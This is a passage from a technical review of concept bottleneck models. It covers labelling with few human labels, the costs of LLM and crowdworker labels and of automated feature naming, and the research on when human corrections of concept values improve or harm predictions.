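The tests used existing labels from four datasets in place of an expert's. Each run started with 40 fully labelled images and added 60 images' worth of labels in each of five rounds. The table gives the F1 score for the concepts, averaged over the "present" and "absent" classes. The percentages show the share of the training labels that VH-CBM and the CBM with few labels used.

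| Model | Shapes3D (0.71%) | CelebA (1.4%) | Skin lesions (4.8%) | CUB (7.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, all labels | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| CBM, few labels | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| LaBo | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP, uncertain concepts | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP, random images | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
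| VH-CBM with DINOv3, uncertain concepts | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| VH-CBM with DINOv3, random images | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

A few hundred labelled images work better than none. On CUB, VH-CBM scores 0.82 with CLIP and 0.89 with DINOv3, while VLG-CBM scores 0.79. With DINOv3, VH-CBM also beats the fully labelled CBM, but that CBM uses ResNet-18, a much older and smaller backbone, which probably explains some of the difference.

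CUB also suits the method unusually well. A random sample of 340 photographs covers about 160 of the 200 species. If Debole and colleagues used the usual voted labels, one labelled photograph gives the right labels for its whole species, and the GP only has to place new photographs near labelled ones of the same species. Concepts that vary within a class would be a harder test.

On skin lesions, a few human labels gave a score of 0.67, against 0.42 for the models without any. A score of 0.42 is no better than reporting every concept as absent, which would score about 0.46 for a concept present in one image in seven. The seven concepts are types of lesion, and the task is to say whether the lesion is benign or malignant, so a dermatologist who can label the type has already made the diagnosis. The result therefore doesn't show that a few labels are enough for findings such as a blue-white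 veil.

### What the Gaussian process adds

A linear probe is a natural baseline for VH-CBM because it can use the same image vectors and the same number of labels. VH-CBM had better concept scores in six of the eight combinations of dataset and backbone. With DINOv3, the probe matched or slightly outperformed it on CelebA and skin lesions, and Debole and colleagues suspect that a linear model is enough to predict those concepts. However, the probe's labels came from random images, whereas VH-CBM selected which concepts to label. When both used random images, VH-CBM had better scores in only four of the eight combinations.

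VH-CBM's advantage is clearer in calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives concepts a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are present. VH-CBM's calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04 on every dataset. The probe did equally well on Shapes3D, but its error was 0.23 on CUB and 0.28 on CelebA. Good calibration could save users time by showing which concept values are worth checking.

With only a few labels, VH-CBM had a lower disentanglement score on CelebA than the fully labelled CBM: 0.40 with CLIP and 0.43 with DINOv3, compared with 0.75. The experiments measured only the quality of the concepts and the uncorrected predictions, not how VH-CBM responds to corrections.

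### The labels behind the 7%

Active selection in VH-CBM uses as many labels as random selection but spreads them over more images. On CUB, random selection takes 60 photographs per round and labels all 112 concepts in each, for a total of 6,720 labels. Active selection draws 95 photographs at random, which gives 10,640 image-concept pairs, and requests labels for the 6,720 most uncertain pairs.

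Over five rounds, the expert therefore has to look at up to 515 photographs instead of 340. This hardly matters if each judgement takes the same time. But if a radiologist spends most of the time opening and studying a scan, recording every finding on fewer scans takes less time.

The budget also leaves out the labels used to tune the method. Debole and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by measuring concept F1 on a validation set, which for CUB has about 1,200 photographs. If they used all the labels in that set, tuning took another 134,400 labels, more than three times as many as the GP was trained on. Someone starting without labels would have to keep the published settings or label some validation images as well.

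Working in rounds also means waiting for the GPs to be refitted. On CUB or CelebA, this takes about 45 minutes per round on a powerful A100 graphics processor, because the implementation fits one concept after another. On skin lesions it takes two minutes. Fitting the concepts in parallel would shorten the wait.

### Does it pay to choose the labels?

Active learning means choosing what to label so that a model learns faster. Debole and colleagues present it as a way to cut labelling costs further, but their results are mixed. With CLIP, choosing uncertain concepts raised F1 by 0.01 to 0.03. With DINOv3, choosing random images did better on three datasets and equally well on CUB. Both strategies average 0.77 across the eight combinations of model and dataset.

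One possible reason is that a model can be uncertain about a concept but still learn little from its label. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested a strategy that accounts for this. Its model predicts which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, using ten concepts such as helpfulness, honesty and readability. Each concept label records which response is better in that respect.

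They chose the labels with the highest expected information gain. For a possible label *s*, the gain is

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(s \mid \theta)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(s \mid \theta))\big]$$

Here θ is a plausible version of the model, and *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty. The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the separate versions' predictions. If two versions both give a 50% chance that the first response is more honest, the averaged prediction has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, but so does each separate prediction, so the gain is 0. If one version gives 90% and the other gives 10%, the average is still 50%, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The gain is then 0.53 bits, because the label would help show which version is right.

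This strategy improved concept accuracy faster than random selection, while choosing the concepts with the highest predicted variance made little difference. The model predicted the preferred response about equally well under every strategy. The labels came from GPT-4o, so the experiment is evidence about which labels to request, but not about how people would answer.

### Machine labels against human ones

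The other way to reduce human labelling is to have a strong model do it. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* compares GPT-4.1's labels with the human labels in CUB. The test uses 25 random photographs for each of the 293 attributes, out of 312, that have at least 50 positive examples.

| What GPT-4.1 sees | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| A grid of 25 photographs and the concept's name | 65.9% |
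| The same grid and 25 reference photographs of the concept | 69.5% |
| One photograph at a time and the reference photographs | 74.0% |

These figures understate GPT-4.1's accuracy, because the crowdworkers' labels are noisy and the distinction between a red belly and a rufous one is partly subjective. If crowdworkers are wrong 13% of the time, a rate that another study measured on easier concepts, a perfect labeller would agree with them on 87% of the labels. A second crowdworker with the same error rate would agree on 77%, since two labels match when both are right or both are wrong (0.87² + 0.13²). GPT-4.1, given one photograph at a time, agrees with the crowdworkers' labels about as often as this second crowdworker would, though the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent.

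To test whether the reference photographs lead GPT-4.1 to label by resemblance, the researchers replaced 5 of the 25 with photographs of a different concept. They then added one photograph of that second concept, without the first, to each grid. GPT-4.1 wrongly reported the first concept in 23.2% of the added photographs and in 19.8% of the other photographs without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 293 added photographs, the data are also compatible with an increase of about 8 percentage points.

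The test doesn't cover the harder case in which all the reference photographs share an irrelevant property, such as a dark head. This kind of case produces systematic errors.

Having GPT-4.1 label about 1,000 images per concept in grids cost $0.14 per concept, and naming the concept cost another $0.02. For the 278 concepts of CUB, that comes to about $44. For the 2,648 concepts of ImageNet, labelling cost $370 and naming about $53. Showing GPT-4.1 one ImageNet photograph at a time would have taken months instead of days. It would also have raised the labelling cost to $9,250, or about $0.0035 per label, which is close to what crowdworkers charge.

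### Paying people to check a name

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $0.06 to select the images that showed a given concept from a set of 15, or $0.004 per judgement. The workers' error rate was 13% for clear concepts such as "lizard".

One study evaluated automatically written names for single activations (often called neurons) in image classifiers. A good name should fit weak activations as well as strong ones, so the study's measure was the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the named concept across all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Checking one name this way would cost $600 with three workers per image. The study reduced the cost to $0.72 by using 90 images and two workers per image.

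Most of the reduction in labels comes from choosing which images to label. A random sample of 90 images may contain no examples of a concept such as "lizard". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore favour images on which the activation and the concept's presence, as estimated by SigLIP (a model similar to CLIP), are both far from average. They then correct for the uneven selection, so an image that was ten times as likely to be picked counts one-tenth as much. This method matched the accuracy of random selection with about a thirtieth of the labels.

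The rest comes from combining the workers' answers by Bayes' rule, which matters most for rare concepts. If a concept is present in 1% of images, a worker with a 13% error rate looking at 1,000 random images will find about 9 of the 10 real cases and wrongly report about 129 others. Even when two workers both report the concept, the probability that it is there is only

$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31$$

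The number of judgements needed fell to about a fifth when SigLIP's estimate for each image replaced the fixed 1%. If SigLIP gives a 50% chance that the concept is present, two positive answers raise it to 98%. But this makes the check less independent of SigLIP. If SigLIP wrongly gives 0.1%, the lowest value allowed, to a concept that is present, two workers who correctly report it raise the probability to only 4%. Human answers alone are therefore better for finding concepts that a labelling model misses.

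The full study checked 1,000 names for $720. Oikarinen and colleagues say the same accuracy would have cost $108,000 without their two improvements. The expected error in each correlation was still about 12%, or 16% without SigLIP's estimates in the final step. The researchers also warn that crowdworkers can't judge concepts that require special knowledge. Those concepts would need an expert such as a dermatologist, whose time would cost far more than $0.004 per judgement.

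### The price of naming features automatically

For language models, the largest cost is usually naming SAE features and testing the names, because one SAE can have more than 100,000 features. Three works report this cost.

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes each feature as a pattern, written in a structured language, that matching text must fit. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) names features of Llama 3.2 1B from 40 strongly activating examples each. A model then scores each name by using it to predict which sentences activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has a model propose a name, write test cases for it and revise it, in four rounds. The table also includes the image-based prices of Mechanistic CBM for comparison.

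| Source | Date | Model used | Task | Features | Cost per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Semantic Regexes* | October 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | Naming | about 320,000 | $0.0002 |
| *Semantic Regexes* | October 2025 | GPT-4o | Naming | about 320,000 | $0.0034 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts* | July 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Naming | 540 | $0.009 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts* | July 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Scoring the name | 540 | $0.083 |
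| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery* | May 2026 | GPT-4o-mini | Naming with revisions | 26 | $0.006 |
| *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* | March 2026 | GPT-4.1 | Naming from images | 2,999 | $0.02 |

The prices in the first two rows are estimates from token counts, and total $65 and $1,088 for all the features in a set of SAEs for GPT-2. Repeated revision costs 34 times as much as asking once, which implies that a single request to GPT-4o-mini costs about $0.0002, consistent with the first row. With the most expensive models, each revised name would cost up to $0.13.

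Scoring a feature's name with GPT-4.1 cost nine times as much as writing it, so a budget that covers only naming omits most of the cost. Features that are hard to interpret add to the cost. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports spending $28.76 to judge 141 features of a model that predicts protein structures, or $1.69 per feature that passed. Judging only features that recurred in independently trained SAEs would have cut the cost per passing feature to $0.33, but it would have found fewer features, and training the extra SAEs also costs money.

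Some features can be skipped because they never activate on the sampled text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), this was true of 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE over a sample of 10 million tokens in short passages. With longer passages, the share fell to 5%.

Spending more doesn't reliably produce better names. In *Semantic Regexes*, using GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini cost about 17 times as much but barely changed the scores of the structured descriptions on 520 features. The same model wrote and judged the descriptions each time, so this isn't a clean comparison. Oikarinen and colleagues used MAIA, a GPT-4o agent that can edit images to test possible explanations, and paid $65 to name 100 neurons in one image classifier and $116 to name 100 in another. In their human study, MAIA's names had an average correlation of 0.12 with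 the neurons' activations, compared with 0.16 for names from the much simpler CLIP-Dissect.

### Labelling texts for named concepts

Once the concepts have names, labelling texts for them with a language model is cheap. The figures in *Semantic Regexes* correspond to $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o-mini. At those prices, labelling 100,000 texts for ten concepts each, a million labels in total, would cost about $11, assuming 600 input tokens per text, including the instructions, and 30 output tokens. With GPT-4o, it would cost about $180.

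Labels from an LLM may cost less if they aren't needed immediately. *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* (2024) halved the cost of labelling texts with GPT-4o-mini by letting OpenAI return the results within 24 hours.

At these prices, even a small human check can cost more than the labelling. Checking ten concepts in 500 of the texts takes 5,000 judgements, which would cost $20 at the crowdworkers' rate for images. Texts would probably cost more because they take longer to read.

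## When do corrections help, and when do they hurt?

Correcting a concept takes someone's time, but it often improves the prediction. On the knee X-rays, two corrections cut the typical error by about a quarter. A correction can also turn a right prediction into a wrong one, even if the person making it is right about the concept.

### How researchers score corrections

Most studies copy true concept values from the dataset into the model and plot an intervention curve, as Koh and colleagues did. The curve's shape depends on the order of the corrections, which can be random or can start with the concepts the model is least confident about or the ones most likely to change the prediction. Some papers reduce the curve to one number, such as its average height.

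Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, measure the damage directly. If *R*(*S*) is the average loss after correcting a set of concepts *S*, and *R*(∅) is the loss with no corrections, the harm is

$$\eta(S) = R(S) - R(\varnothing)$$

For a fixed set of concepts, this measure is intervenability with the sign reversed, so a positive value means that the corrections made predictions worse. Correcting only some of the concepts can make predictions worse even if correcting all of them would help. This matters because a user with 50 concepts to check will probably correct only a few.

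Corrections can raise a CBM's accuracy and still not justify using it, because an ordinary network that gets no help may be more accurate. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore compare the corrected CBM with such a network. In one of their tests, corrections raised a CBM's accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%, but the ordinary network scored 88%.

### When surrogate labels serve as the truth

These tests need true concept values, but researchers without human labels often use the surrogate labels instead, so the tests then measure agreement with the labelling model.

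If a VLM labels every photograph of water as "boat", a model trained on its labels to recognise lakes will learn that a high "boat" score is evidence for a lake. The concept layer might then give a low "boat" score to a photograph of a lake with no boats, and the model might wrongly predict "field". If the program sets the score to match the VLM's label, the prediction changes to "lake" and the test counts a success. A person would truthfully say that there is no boat, which would keep the score low and leave the prediction as "field".

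Laguna and colleagues relied on CLIP's labels throughout their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments, so those results don't show how a model responds to a person's corrections. To test that, someone has to label at least some of the test images by hand.

### How leakage makes a true correction harmful

Suppose a model has to tell species A from species B, and both have a yellow belly. The concept is no help in separating them, but the score can be. If the model gives "yellow belly" a score of 0.6 for birds of species A and 0.3 for birds of species B, the head can compute

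$$4 \times \text{score} - 1.8$$

and predict A when the result is positive. Species A gets 0.6 and species B gets −0.6, so both predictions are right. A birdwatcher then sees a bird of species B with a score of 0.3 and, correctly, sets the score to 1. The head computes 4 − 1.8 = 2.2 and predicts A.

The difference between 0.6 and 0.3 was leakage, because it carried information about the species but none about the belly. The correction erased that information. The head had also never received a score of 1 in training, so training did not ensure a sensible output for that value.

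In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that this happens because CBM training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. To measure the leakage, they left some known properties off the concept list. They then trained one classifier to guess a missing property from the true concept labels, and another to guess it from those labels plus the model's scores. On Shapes3D, the scores of an ordinary CBM removed about 18% of the uncertainty about missing properties that were useful for the task, and about 21% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. The figures for useful properties were much lower on CUB (3.8%) and AwA2 (1.4%).

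The researchers then corrected concepts on CIFAR-10, CUB and AwA2, both in random order and starting with the least confident predictions. Correcting several concepts could increase the error of ordinary CBMs. Models whose heads receive yes-or-no values instead of graded scores responded better. On AwA2, where there was little leakage, all the models responded almost identically. This fits the leakage explanation, although AwA2 is also an easy dataset.

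Their remedy adds a penalty that pulls each score towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. This leaves less room for other information in the score, and users know what value to enter when they correct it. The penalty improved the response to corrections, but at its strongest it lowered accuracy without corrections on CUB from 77.6% to 73.5%. On MPI3D, a set of images of simple objects, accuracy at naming the object's shape fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, because the listed concepts contained little information about shape.

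Limiting leakage doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalised the total information the concepts hold about the input, and the accuracy of a jointly trained CBM on CUB rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. One likely reason this differs from Almudévar and colleagues' result is that they had withheld more than half of CUB's attribute groups, so leakage could improve their models' accuracy more.

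### The case for some leakage

If two species differ only in the crown and "black crown" isn't on the list, a model that uses nothing but the listed concepts can't tell them apart, even if a person corrects every concept. Leaked information about the crown would solve the problem. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* therefore argues that leakage can be harmless. As Verghese and colleagues restate the argument, two conditions must hold:

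- Sufficiency: the extra information covers everything relevant to the answer that the concepts leave out.
- Localisation: what the model knows about a listed concept is in that concept's own score, so a correction replaces all of it.

Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can do harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. Their proof uses a model with one listed concept and a residual, an extra channel for unnamed information. Suppose the listed concept is the yellow belly (*c*) and the missing one is the black crown (*u*), each 0 or 1, and the right answer is *c* + 2*u*. The residual stores 1 if the crown value differs from the predicted belly value and 0 if they are the same, and the head recovers the crown value by comparing the residual with the predicted belly value.

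For a bird with a yellow belly and a black crown, the right answer is 1 + 2 = 3. The model wrongly predicts 0 for the belly, and the residual is 1. With this residual, the head computes the crown as the opposite of the belly, which correctly gives 1, and outputs 0 + 2 = 2. When a birdwatcher corrects the belly to 1, the residual stays at 1, so the head computes the crown as 0 and outputs 1 + 0 = 1. The correction raises the squared error from 1 to 4, and would raise it further if the crown had a larger weight in the answer.

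A residual that stored the crown directly would have given the same uncorrected answer, 2. Ordinary training is based only on uncorrected answers, so it does not favor the version in which corrections work.

### Partial corrections on CUB

To see how often this matters, Verghese and colleagues added concept scores and a 32-dimensional residual to a frozen CLIP backbone. They ran the experiment 80 times, each time using human labels for a different set of 50 of CUB's 312 attributes, and tried 512 random correction orders for each model.

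With ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. Adding the loss after all corrections to the training objective changed this to a fall of 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still did harm at some point along the way. The researchers then added a penalty for any single correction that raises the loss:

$$\max\big(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big)$$

Here ℓ is the loss for one example, *S* is a random set of concepts that the program has already corrected, and *i* is the next concept to correct. In the example above, the penalty would be 4 − 1 = 3. With this penalty, the share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

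The percentages overstate the problem, because an order counted as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any point. A rise of 0.0198 roughly corresponds to the probability of the right species falling from 50% to 49%, and the largest rise along the way under the second training method averaged only 0.0054. These are averages over the test images, so the loss may have risen much more on some images.

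More worryingly, the corrections helped very little. Even after training for corrections, supplying 50 human labels reduced the loss by only 0.0019, which is like raising a probability from 50% to 50.1%. Most of the information the head used apparently came from the residual. CUB's labels for individual photographs are also noisy, so some of the corrections were probably wrong.

Corrections did more harm when the 50 attributes gave less information about the species. In a synthetic test, they also did more harm when the missing concepts were more important, and 84% of the correction orders did harm under ordinary training.

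Fine-tuning for intervenability also trains the head on partial corrections, but it doesn't penalize a correction that makes the prediction worse than it was after the previous correction.

### Errors that cancel out

Partial corrections can do harm even without leakage. *TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) presents a CBM that compares two brain scans of a patient with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The model estimates the tumour's size in each scan, computes the percentage change with a fixed formula, and classifies the response to treatment as complete, partial, stable or progressive. Volume growth of 40% or more counts as a sign of progression.

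Suppose the tumour measures 10 cm³ in both scans and the model estimates 15 cm³ in both. Both estimates are wrong, but the change between them is 0%, so the model correctly classifies the tumour as stable. If a doctor corrects only the first estimate to 10 cm³, the change becomes +50% and the model predicts progression. Correcting the second estimate as well would bring the change back to 0% and the prediction back to stable.

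Tarek and colleagues replaced between one and eight concepts with their true values and measured the macro-F1, the average F1 score over the four classes. Without corrections, it was 0.477. When they chose the concepts at random, it fell below 0.477 with more than two corrections and averaged 0.392 over one to eight corrections. The researchers attribute this to inconsistencies between the sizes, the percentage changes and the concepts that depend on them. When they corrected the most useful concepts first, the macro-F1 averaged 0.576.

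The second figure is a best case, because the concepts were ranked by how much each one improved the results on the same patients. The "true" sizes also came from a program that outlines tumours automatically, so the test partly measures agreement with that program. The dataset is small, with 361 pairs of scans from 91 patients. Still, the harm from random corrections is more striking because TRACE was trained with random corrections throughout.

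The concept set was probably incomplete too. Applying the clinical thresholds directly to the true measurements gave a macro-F1 of only 0.346. Tarek and colleagues suggest that the doctors' labels also reflect factors outside the measurements, such as steroid use and the patient's general condition.

### Testing corrections when the rule is known

With real data, it is hard to tell why a correction failed. The label may be wrong, the concept list may be missing a concept, or the model may be at fault. Skirzyński and colleagues separate these causes by generating the data themselves. Their main benchmark contains pictures of two types of fictional robot, Glorps and Drents, which differ in body parts such as feet, hands and knees. The researchers choose the rule that determines a robot's type, and they can change how visible each part is, which concepts are listed, how accurate the labels are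 and who makes the corrections.

The table gives a CBM's accuracy after correcting up to one concept, up to three, or all of them. The program chose the concepts most likely to change the prediction.

| Concept set | Source of corrections | None | One | Three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the true rule | True values | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Concepts in the true rule | Expert who is right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
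| Concepts in the true rule | Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| List an annotator would write | True values | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Same list, labelled by CLIP | True values | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| List written by a language model | True values | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |

With the right concepts and true values, one correction per robot gave nearly all of the possible gain. A fallible expert helped most by making only one correction. Further corrections lowered accuracy, probably because the model was already right about most of the other concepts more than 80% of the time.

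The language model was also right about 80% of the time, but its corrections hurt performance. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot has knees, which it could only guess. The CBM couldn't recognise knees either, so this was the concept that most needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the language model's answers about knees with the simulated expert's, the language model's corrections helped and the simulated expert's did not. An expert's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its corrections will help.

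The knee example also shows that a model that is more accurate before corrections can be less accurate after them. A version of the CBM trained to give knees no weight was more accurate before corrections, since it no longer relied on a concept it couldn't detect. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only 1 or 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the original, which ended up more accurate.

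A second benchmark accounts for the work of checking concepts. A model classifies completed Sudoku boards as valid or invalid using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It must be 99% accurate on the boards it classifies, and it passes the rest to a person, who can check individual concepts. With blurry images, checking up to three concepts per doubtful board raised the work saved by a CBM from 58.8% to 66.6%. Checking all 27 settled more boards, but the extra checking took as much work as it saved.

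### A model corrected with its own answers

The last two rows of the robot table are the most relevant to models built without human labels. The model with CLIP's labels is a label-free CBM, and correcting all its concepts lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, little better than chance.

To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each model's own concept scores to 0 or 1 instead of replacing them with the true values. A score of 0.6 became 1, for example, so the model's prediction about whether the concept was present did not change. Accuracy still fell by about as much as it did with the true values. The models must therefore have relied on the exact scores, which any correction erases.

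For example, suppose species A scores 0.9 for "yellow belly" and species B scores 0.6, and the head computes 4 × score − 3. The results are 0.6 and −0.6, so both predictions are right. Rounding both scores to 1 makes both results 1, so the model classifies every bird as species A.

With concepts from the true rule or the annotator's list, every type of model did better when given the true concept values than when using its own answers. The drop for automated concepts also appeared on two real datasets, so it isn't limited to drawings of robots. But CLIP may be worse at judging a robot's feet than a bird's belly, so the size of the drop may differ on natural photographs.

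### Inputs unlike the training data

The annotator's list failed for a different reason. The robots have ten kinds of feet, five pointed and five flat, and the true rule depends only on whether the feet are pointed. The training images showed only six of the ten kinds, so an annotator who listed the feet in those images would have listed six separate concepts. In the test images, 40% of the robots had one of the other four kinds.

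For these robots, all six foot concepts are absent, so they give the head no information about whether the feet are pointed. With every concept corrected, the CBM classified 77% of these robots and 92% of the others correctly. When the list had a single concept for foot shape, the figures were 91% and 93%. A broader concept can therefore keep corrections useful on unfamiliar inputs, where narrower ones fail despite having correct values.

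Leaked information did not fill the gap well enough for any of the four types of CBM to outperform the ordinary network with this list, even with perfect corrections. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector, did encode the shape of the unfamiliar feet, and a probe trained on robots with those feet could predict it with 99% accuracy. But probes trained on the familiar feet were only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones, and the model's head was also trained only on familiar feet. *V-CEM* similarly found that concept embedding models respond much less to corrections on unfamiliar data.

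Leakage that helps on familiar inputs may therefore be unavailable when the inputs change. A correction can also be a small change of this kind. If a user corrects only one of two concepts that nearly always occur together, the head receives a combination it was never trained on. Verghese and colleagues think this explains much of the harm from partial corrections.

In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) hid the background of each photograph. On CUB, a CBM's concept accuracy fell from 90.8% to 85.3%, but its species accuracy fell from 65.3% to 36.0%. They didn't try correcting the concepts on the masked photographs, which would have shown how much of the drop in species accuracy came from wrong concept values.

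### Deliberately wrong corrections

Huang and colleagues also tested false corrections by deliberately replacing a model's concepts with wrong values. If the model's answer stays the same, the answer must come from something other than the concepts. This test can expose a model that looks like a CBM but largely bypasses its concepts.

One study compared ordinary CBMs, concept embedding models and its own modified CBM, which encourages parts of the network that respond to the same concept to work together. On CUB, the modified CBM gained nearly as much from true concept values as the ordinary one, and the concept embedding model gained less. When all the values were false, the concept embedding model also lost less accuracy than the modified CBM. The pattern was similar on AwA2 and CelebA. The smaller gain and smaller loss both suggest that concept embedding models depend less on the concept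 values, though each result comes from a single training run.

A large drop in accuracy is harder to interpret than a small one. False values for every concept describe a bird that can't exist, and a head may fail on it just because the input is strange. The label-free CBM lost accuracy even when its own answers replaced its scores, so a large drop doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts as intended. Sensitivity also has a drawback for users, because a model that responds strongly to true corrections will usually respond strongly to mistaken ones.

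### How far the results apply to frozen backbones

Much of this evidence, including the tests by Almudévar, Huang and Tarek and their colleagues, comes from models with concept labels for every training example and backbones that were updated during training, although Tarek and colleagues froze the backbone partway through. Training such models to predict the right answer can push extra information into the concept scores.

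Training the concept layer on a frozen backbone before training the head removes that pressure, but the concept scores can still leak other information. The scores are graded values computed from activations that contain far more information than the named concepts, which is why even random directions support accurate predictions. The label-free CBM, which trains its concept layer without using class labels, had the largest drop in the robot tests.

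A residual adds a further risk because correcting a concept leaves the residual unchanged. Galliamov and colleagues make this criticism of post-hoc CBMs, and Verghese and colleagues' results on CUB support it for a frozen backbone with human labels. Concept errors can cancel out with any backbone, because the cancellation depends on how the head combines the concepts.

The effects are less clear when a person edits activations through a probe. The edit can also change information that nobody has named, so it may avoid the outdated residual, but it may equally change something it shouldn't. None of these studies tested such edits, and the chest X-ray results remain the main evidence that the edits can fail without fine-tuning.

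Before asking an expert for help, anyone with a concept layer on a frozen backbone can at least check for the worst kind of leakage by replacing the concept scores with the model's own rounded predictions and measuring accuracy. This check requires class labels for some test images but no concept labels. If accuracy falls sharply, correcting concepts to their true values is likely to lower it too.

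## How can fewer corrections at test time do more?

A correction is a kind of concept label, because it records whether one concept is present in one input. But it affects only the prediction for that input, whereas a training label can improve every later prediction. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that a CBM for birds needed about 13 corrections per photograph to raise its accuracy from 68% to 90%, even though each correction covered a whole group of concepts, such as those for belly colour. Correcting all of CUB's roughly 5,800 test photographs at that rate would take about 75,000 corrections.

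A program can reduce the work of correcting concepts by asking the user about the most useful ones first. It can also use each answer to update related concepts that the user hasn't checked.

### Choosing which concept to ask about

A common policy is to ask about the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. According to *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, earlier work found that halving the error took an average of 12 corrections with this policy and 43 when concepts were chosen at random.

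But a concept can be uncertain and still make no difference to the answer. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore scored each concept *k* in their Sudoku test by

$$\frac{\hat q_k\,(1-\hat q_k)\;\big|\,h(k=1)-h(k=0)\,\big|}{c_k}$$

Here *q̂* is the predicted probability that the concept is present, *h* is the model's probability for the answer when the concept is set to 1 or 0, and *c* is the cost of checking the concept. The product *q̂*(1 − *q̂*) is largest when *q̂* is 50%.

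Suppose the bird from the earlier example has scores of 0.2 for "yellow belly", 0.9 for "black crown" and 0.5 for "long tail", which counts equally for both species. The uncertainty policy selects the tail, even though correcting it can't change the prediction. Setting the belly to 1 or 0 gives species A a probability of 89% or 29%, a difference of 0.60, so the belly scores 0.16 × 0.60 = 0.096. The crown scores only 0.022 and the tail scores 0. If checking the belly took five times as long as checking the crown, the belly's score would fall to 0.019, and the crown would be checked first.

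After each answer, the program recalculates the scores. It stops when the model is confident enough to classify the board, when no remaining concept would change the probability, or when it reaches a fixed limit. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) also combines a concept's uncertainty with its expected effect on the prediction.

A good policy for selecting which concepts to correct can matter more than some design choices in the model. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compared several ways of passing concept scores to the head. The differences between them shrank much faster with a good policy than with random selection.

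*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) found that ranking concepts by their potential gain for the current image resolved mistakes with fewer corrections than a fixed ranking by importance, but the test used only misclassified images and aimed each correction at the right class, which a real user may not know.

These policies also depend on the model's own probabilities. If the model gives "yellow belly" a probability of 2% for a bird that has one, both the uncertainty policy and the expected-effect score will tend to skip the concept that most needs correcting. Well-calibrated concept scores, such as those of VH-CBM, should make this less common.

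### How one correction can update another

In most CBMs, when a user confirms that a bird has a yellow belly, the score for "yellow breast" doesn't change. A stochastic CBM predicts a normal distribution over all the concept scores, and its covariance matrix determines how far a correction to one score moves the others.

Suppose the scores for "yellow belly" and "yellow breast" have means of −1 and −0.5, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. On this scale, called the logit scale, 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%. The birdwatcher corrects the belly to 2, which is 3 above its mean. The breast's mean then becomes

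$$-0.5 + 0.8 \times 3 = 1.9$$

and its variance falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A score of −0.5 corresponds to a probability of 38%, and 1.9 corresponds to 87%, so the model now expects a yellow breast as well.

If *S* is the set of corrected concepts, *R* is the rest, and *η* holds the values the user supplies, the general rule is

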